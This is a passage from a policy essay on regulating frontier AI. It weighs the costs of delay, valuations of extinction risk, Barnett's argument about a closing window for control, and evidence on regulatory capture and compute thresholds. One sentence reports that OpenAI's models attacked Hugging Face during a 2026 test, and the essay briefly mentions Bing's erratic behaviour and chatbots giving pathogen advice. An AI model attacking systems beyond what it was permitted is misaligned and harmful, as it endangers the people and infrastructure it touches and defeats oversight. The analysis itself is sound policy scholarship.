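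However, those few companies supply everyone else. Italy's order named one company but disrupted the work of programmers across the country. The main drawback of a frontier rule is therefore likely to be delay. If developers can complete the required tests and paperwork during training, the public loses very little. If officials hold back a finished model for three months, all its future users can still use the previous model, but they lose three months of whatever the new one does better.

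The French study suggests a risk for laws with compute thresholds. If heavy duties begin at 10^26 FLOP, a developer may train a slightly smaller model to avoid them, much as French companies stop at 49 employees. Developers have little reason to do this if the duty is to publish a safety framework, but they would have much more reason if they had to apply for a licence.

### What a lower risk is worth

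In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculated how much people should be willing to pay for a lower risk. He started from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head.

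Let s be the share of GDP that society spends on reducing the risk. The best s satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones's cautious figure is 0.01. The risk of extinction is 1%, and the value of a life is 180 times a person's yearly consumption. This gives

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP. For an economy of $30 trillion, that is more than $500 billion a year. The value of future generations would come on top.

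Under its central assumptions, Jones's full model puts the best amount to spend at 15.8%. When he drew the assumptions at random, the average was 8.1%, but the best amount was zero in 33.1% of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1%, with the other central assumptions unchanged, also reduces the best amount to zero. The model therefore does not settle the dispute between worried experts and sceptical forecasters, since its answer depends on which of them is right about the risk.

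In Jones's model of safety spending, AI develops at the same pace however much society spends. But society can also accept slower growth in exchange for safety. Jones's own comparison was with Covid, when Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

The French estimate can serve as a test. Suppose that a frontier rule cost as much as the French labour rules, or 2.2% of consumption. Over the 40 years that an average person has left, the loss would be

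0.022 × 40 = 0.88 years of consumption

Dividing by the 180 years at which Jones values a life gives 0.5%. Even such an expensive rule would be worth having if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by half a percentage point, and a simple reporting duty would need to lower it by far less. No study shows that any rule would lower the risk by half a point. The value of life can also count against delay. In an earlier paper, Jones found that people should accept fairly large risks from AI if it would also help them live longer.

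### When harm cannot be undone

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman asked how fast society should adopt a powerful technology while it is still learning about the dangers. According to Jones's summary, they found that delaying adoption can be best if the harm is irreversible.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a technology is worth $2 trillion if safe, but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause a net loss of $5 trillion. If it is safe, waiting a year costs $100 billion in lost benefits.

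| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt now | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = $1.30 trillion |
| Wait a year and find out whether it is flawed | 0.9 × 1.9 = $1.71 trillion |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0.9 × 1.9 − 0.1 × 5 = $1.21 trillion |
| Adopt now, if users could stop the harm after losing $100 billion | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 0.1 = $1.79 trillion |

Adopting the technology now is worth the risk, but waiting a year is better if the flaw comes to light in that time. If nobody learns anything during the year, waiting is the worst choice. If people can stop the harm early, they should adopt it at once and watch it closely.

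Microsoft learned about Bing's strange behaviour largely from its users and could limit the chatbot within days, so a long delay would have made little sense on these grounds. Delay makes more sense for a dangerous open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. The case for delay therefore depends on how a company releases a model as well as on what the model can do.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster technological progress can justify slower adoption if the possible damage grows with the benefits. Companies that do not bear all the damage from a technology adopt it too quickly. But their model concerns the spread of a technology from one industry to another, so it supports caution about putting AI in charge of a power grid more directly than it supports a limit on training.

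### Waiting for evidence

In the June 2023 essay, Andreessen asked those who feared extinction for a testable hypothesis and a way to tell when the danger was getting close. He thought existing laws banned every bad use of AI that anyone had proposed, and that society could ban new ones as it identified them. He also wanted governments to use AI to defend against attacks.

There is a good case for waiting to regulate, because lawmakers in 2023 had little data on what frontier models could do, and a rule based on a bad guess can be hard to repeal. Bostrom worried that a premature pause would leave people less willing to accept one when it mattered. But waiting to ban a harmful use until after it appears works only if society can survive the first occurrence, as it can with a new kind of fraud. Criminal law also requires someone to prosecute, and no criminal was directing OpenAI's models when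 they attacked Hugging Face during a test in 2026.

Waiting may also make later action impossible. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argued that governments can control the training of a dangerous model much more easily than its use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

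Better algorithms also make training harder to control. Barnett cited estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 after a little over six years at the slower rate, or less than two years at the faster one. Inspectors who can find a data centre with 100,000 chips could easily miss a room with 100.

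Barnett listed 15 developments that could weaken governments' control over AI and judged how easily governments could reverse each one. Barnett rated five as almost impossible to reverse, including progress in algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. Six were difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody tracks them. The other four, including the political influence of AI companies, were reversible. The ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement, and Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

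Barnett argued for acting early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. Taken alone, this argument is too broad, because it would have justified restrictions in any earlier year. It is more persuasive when the early measures impose little burden. Barnett wanted governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor how companies use chips, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and begin talks between the United States and China, but did not propose stopping AI development now.

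Barnett described the costs as relatively small but did not estimate them. Small costs are plausible for reporting, but less obvious for the proposal to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips, which would make them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead.

Waiting for evidence is also a weak policy if nobody has to produce any. In 2023 developers could keep their test results secret, so officials could have waited years without learning much. Anyone who shares Andreessen's demand for testable claims therefore has a good reason to support compulsory reporting, even if they oppose a licence or a pause.

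## Evidence on whether regulation entrenches large companies

The best-known proposal to license frontier AI development came from OpenAI, which would itself have needed a licence. On May 16, 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take licences away. Brookings noted that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar proposal soon afterwards.

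Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to shut out its rivals through regulatory capture, in which companies shape the regulation that governs them in their own interest. Altman had told the senators that he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, but that they would still have to "comply with things" (Fortune, 2023).

### The accusation

In an October 2023 post quoted by Futurism, Yann LeCun of Meta accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. The same month, Andrew Ng told an Australian newspaper that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Ng thought licensing "would crush innovation", according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

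Ng's letter *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) proposed regulating applications, such as a medical device that uses a model, but not the models themselves. It also blamed people other than large companies, including nonprofits and American officials who feared that foreign adversaries would use open models.

Both men had interests of their own, since LeCun's employer gave its model weights away and Ng's investment fund backs start-ups that build on AI models. But OpenAI had given their argument some support. In March 2023 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, explained why the company no longer published its own methods, and said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". The remark shows that OpenAI was concerned about competition, but not that it wanted the law to stop others from publishing.

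Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made an argument against licensing that does not depend on anyone's motives. In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law, and that governments could catch them only by watching data centres ever more closely as training got cheaper. They thought licensing would gain a few years at most, while leaving the best models in the hands of a few companies.

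### How a licence could favour a large developer

Many compliance costs are fixed, meaning that they hardly depend on a company's size. Suppose that a licence costs $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork, and that every developer would otherwise keep 20% of its revenue as profit:

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Profit without the licence | $2 billion | $10 million |
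| Licence cost as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 40% |
| Profit with the licence | $1.98 billion | −$10 million |

A developer needs $100 million in revenue to break even under this rule, so the small one closes or never starts.

The large developer would not necessarily want the rule. If it won all of the small developer's customers, it would gain $10 million in profit but pay $20 million for the licence. It would come out ahead only if it gained more than $100 million of other companies' revenue because of the rule. So a large company has a motive to lobby for regulation with a fixed cost if many small rivals would disappear, or if one of them might otherwise have grown very large.

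How often a developer has to pay also matters. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that developers constantly update their models, and that a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence. If each licence costs several million dollars, a small company may have to leave known faults in place for months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, face a different obstacle. A licence might require a developer to watch for misuse, repair a safeguard when someone defeats it, or withdraw a dangerous model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this, but one that has published the weights cannot, however much it spends. Such a licence would effectively ban open weights above the threshold, even if the law never mentioned them.

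Those conditions may still be justified, since the main reason to worry about publishing a dangerous model is that it can't be recalled. Legislators can also write the conditions more narrowly. The final text of California's vetoed SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but not other copies.

### Vendors after Europe's data protection law

The best measurement of how regulation affects market concentration covers the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) used software to visit more than 27,000 leading websites throughout 2018, before and after enforcement of the GDPR began on May 25. The software appeared to be a user in France and recorded which outside vendors each site used.

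| Change from before enforcement | One week later | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of vendors, all types | −15% | back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among vendors, all types | +17% | back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Websites dropped vendors but were more likely to keep the biggest ones, and most of the increase in concentration came from Google's and Facebook's growing share. Peukert and colleagues found the same pattern in data collected from the United States.

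Concentration did not depend on whether a website asked its visitors for consent, so it evidently resulted from the websites' own choices of vendor. A site might keep Google because its service is better or because it seems legally safer. So the small vendors lost business because their customers were cautious, on top of whatever they paid to comply. The same could happen under an AI licence if, for example, a bank decided that buying from a famous developer was easier to defend to its regulators.

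The effect mostly faded within seven months, which is only partly reassuring. Johnson and colleagues noted that regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to smaller vendors because nobody was enforcing the law. The study also had no clean comparison group of unaffected websites, and vendor use had been growing for years, so the jump in the first week is much better evidence than anything later in the year. The study measured market shares, not prices, so it does not show that anyone paid more.

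### Licences in other fields

Guha and colleagues examined older licensing systems. A new medicine needs government approval in the United States, and one study of 63 products estimated the median cost of bringing one to market at $1.141 billion. That is a large barrier to a small company, but the figure includes research, so it greatly overstates the cost of the licence. The evidence on licences for health care workers is mixed. Lobbying by doctors' groups made a state more likely to require such licences, as the theory of capture predicts, but the quality of care improved when states began to license previously unregulated work.

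Guha and colleagues were at least as worried that AI rules would not work as intended. They distinguished rules that fail to reduce the harm they target from rules that reduce it but damage something else the public values, such as competition. One Senate proposal would have licensed only companies with very large numbers of users. OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so the proposal would not have covered it just before the release, when coverage mattered most.

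Guha and colleagues' main example of a missed target has become less convincing. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, chatbots gave students the names of four possible pandemic pathogens and advice on obtaining them within an hour. Guha and colleagues found similar pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested that governments might do more good by controlling laboratories and suppliers. That was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023. By 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its best model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Better control of laboratories is still worthwhile, but it is no longer a good argument for leaving the models unregulated.

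Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) supported some regulation, including compulsory reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government supervision, because these would inform officials without requiring a vast new agency. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, also thought that an approval process like the one for medicines would suit frontier AI badly if governments applied it simplistically.

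### What companies asked for in Europe

The Senate hearing is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted, because Congress was not close to passing a licensing law. European legislators, however, were finishing a binding act.

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used internal documents to show that OpenAI had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act, although it was publicly asking for stronger rules. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*, it successfully argued that its general-purpose systems should not count as "high risk", which would have brought strict duties. OpenAI replied that it had commented in September 2022 at policymakers' request. That was eight months before Altman's testimony, so the documents do not prove that the company was telling Washington and Brussels different things at the same time. But on May 24, eight days after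 the hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, a threat he withdrew two days later.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that other large companies also lobbied to avoid or minimise duties for general-purpose models. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, later calculated that 78% of the meetings on AI that high-level European Commission officials held in 2023 were with corporate interests (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). The figure shows who had access to officials, but not what they asked for.

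The opposition that nearly removed these duties came from much smaller companies. On November 9, 2023, France, Germany and Italy turned against rules for such models, and the European Parliament's negotiators reportedly walked out of the meeting two hours early. The three governments wanted developers to regulate themselves. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, attributed the reversal to pressure from national AI companies, particularly Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which feared excessive regulation. Fortune (2023) pointed to Mistral's lobbyist and co-founder Cédric O, a former French digital minister, and to the large German industrial companies that had invested in Aleph Alpha.

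European start-ups behaved as if regulation threatened them more than it threatened their American rivals. But self-regulation would have freed OpenAI and Google from binding rules too, and the American companies were also pushing for weaker regulation. This is hard to reconcile with a plan by the large companies to burden the small ones. The two groups were also less separate than they seemed, since Microsoft invested in Mistral in February 2024.

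### What companies asked for in the United States

The table adds the main American disputes up to 2025:

| Question | Large developers for binding rules | Large developers against them, or for weaker ones |
|---|---|---|
| A federal licence, 2023 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Google, which preferred existing regulators |
| EU duties for general-purpose models, 2022–2023 | None prominent | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft |
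| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Whether states may pass AI laws, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI, which wanted compliance with federal or EU standards to count instead |

OpenAI supported a binding rule in only one of the five disputes, the one least likely to produce a law. Anthropic did so in three of the five. These are prominent cases rather than a random sample of lobbying, and companies do much of their lobbying in private. Still, large developers usually resisted binding rules or tried to soften them.

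SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened OpenAI and its largest rivals but not small ones. A company that wanted regulation purely as a barrier against competitors would have opposed such a bill, so OpenAI's opposition does not show that it didn't want such a barrier.

Altman's change of position is more informative. In 2023 he proposed a licensing and auditing agency to the Senate, but when he returned in May 2025 he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune (2025)). By then OpenAI faced much stronger open-weight competition, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a capable model that anyone could download. If Altman had wanted licences mainly to keep such rivals out, he would have had more reason to ask for them in 2025 than in 2023. But the politics had also changed, so he may have stopped asking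 for licensing because he could not get it.

Anthropic may support rules because it believes in them, or because they burden its rivals more. SB 53 required companies to publish a safety framework, which Anthropic already did, so the company would have to change little while less careful rivals would have to catch up. A former congressional staffer described the second motive to Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. The public can benefit from such a law even if the company supports it for selfish reasons.

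People in the industry have also spent heavily on elections. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pledged tens of millions of dollars for "industry-friendly policies". The money went through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates. The paper describes a single group, but Meta set up its own. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz backed a separate one, whose early targets included Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, so his contribution is only indirect evidence of OpenAI's position. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

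### Capture that makes rules weaker

Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly than LeCun did, as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, whether too strict or too weak. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One said that developers had not yet made enough money from their products to think about protecting them, which is no longer true. The other thought that regulation added little to the barrier to entry when a training run might cost a billion dollars.

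When asked how companies exert influence, the experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. A company sets the agenda when it shapes officials' views of which problems matter and what solutions are normal. For instance, some experts worried that the voluntary commitments of 2023 would become the template for law. Agenda-setting is easier when officials know less than the companies do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance ask for help from experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies.

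Wei and colleagues also cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. But most of the experts they interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The study is based on only 17 interviews, so it is more useful for identifying ways to influence policy than for estimating how common each one is.

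In a larger count, Birhane and colleagues read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they class as capture mechanisms. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles. This fits the view that companies mostly use their influence to oppose rules.

The count is weak evidence of how much capture there is, which Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure. They picked a quarter of the articles from a collection that researchers had assembled while discussing the subject. Two people labelled each article, and for 35 of the 100 they initially had no label in common. The categories are also very broad. A claim that a rule will slow innovation may repeat a lobbyist's line but may also be true, and the economic studies of French labour law and the GDPR suggest that it sometimes is.

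### Whether compute thresholds protect small companies

Supporters of frontier regulation can answer the fixed-cost argument by saying that small companies would not need a licence. Kapoor and Narayanan's own example illustrates this. They cited Falcon, a leading open-weight model of 2023 that its developer trained on 384 chips in 60 days, and estimated the cost at under $1 million. Falcon's largest version at the time had 40 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. This required roughly 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/400 of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order.

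The protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run costs about $17 million after six years, and a law written for the largest companies begins to cover ordinary start-ups.

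Better algorithms create the opposite problem. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. If better algorithms did the same for language models, then after seven years a small company could match the $140 million model with about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, at a cost of roughly $3 million even without cheaper chips. The company would not need a licence, even though its model would be as capable as those the law was meant to cover. Lowering the threshold to cover that model would bring back the burden on small companies.

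California dealt with this by applying the heavier duties in SB 53 only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The $20 million licence in the earlier example would cost such a developer less than 4% of its revenue. The revenue condition protects small companies no matter how cheap training becomes. But it also means lighter duties for a small company with a very dangerous model, a gap much like the one that would have exempted OpenAI before ChatGPT.

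### When fewer rivals might mean a safer race

In some race models, concentration can reduce the risk of catastrophe, although the critics assume that it is bad. In the simple model in the section on theory, the risk falls from 47% with ten firms to 33% with two. In that model, a licence that drove eight developers out of business would make the race safer by concentrating the industry, which is the effect Ng and LeCun objected to. A few companies are also easier to inspect than dozens.

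In other race models, fewer competitors are not always safer, and concentration brings dangers that these models leave out. Kapoor and Narayanan worried that if thousands of products rely on one model, a single flaw can affect all of them. They also thought that licensed companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. Guha and colleagues added that closed models give outside researchers fewer chances to find faults. A government that depends on two developers for its defence and public services may also find it very hard to revoke either developer's licence.

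A government can require safety checks without concentrating the market by charging developers for them in proportion to revenue. In the earlier example, the two developers' licences cost a total of $40 million, about 0.4% of their combined revenue. At that rate, the large developer would pay $39.8 million and the small one about $200,000, and both would stay in business. A central fund could then pay the auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment. Proportional fees would not help a developer of open-weight models if the licence required the developer to be able to withdraw a model after release.
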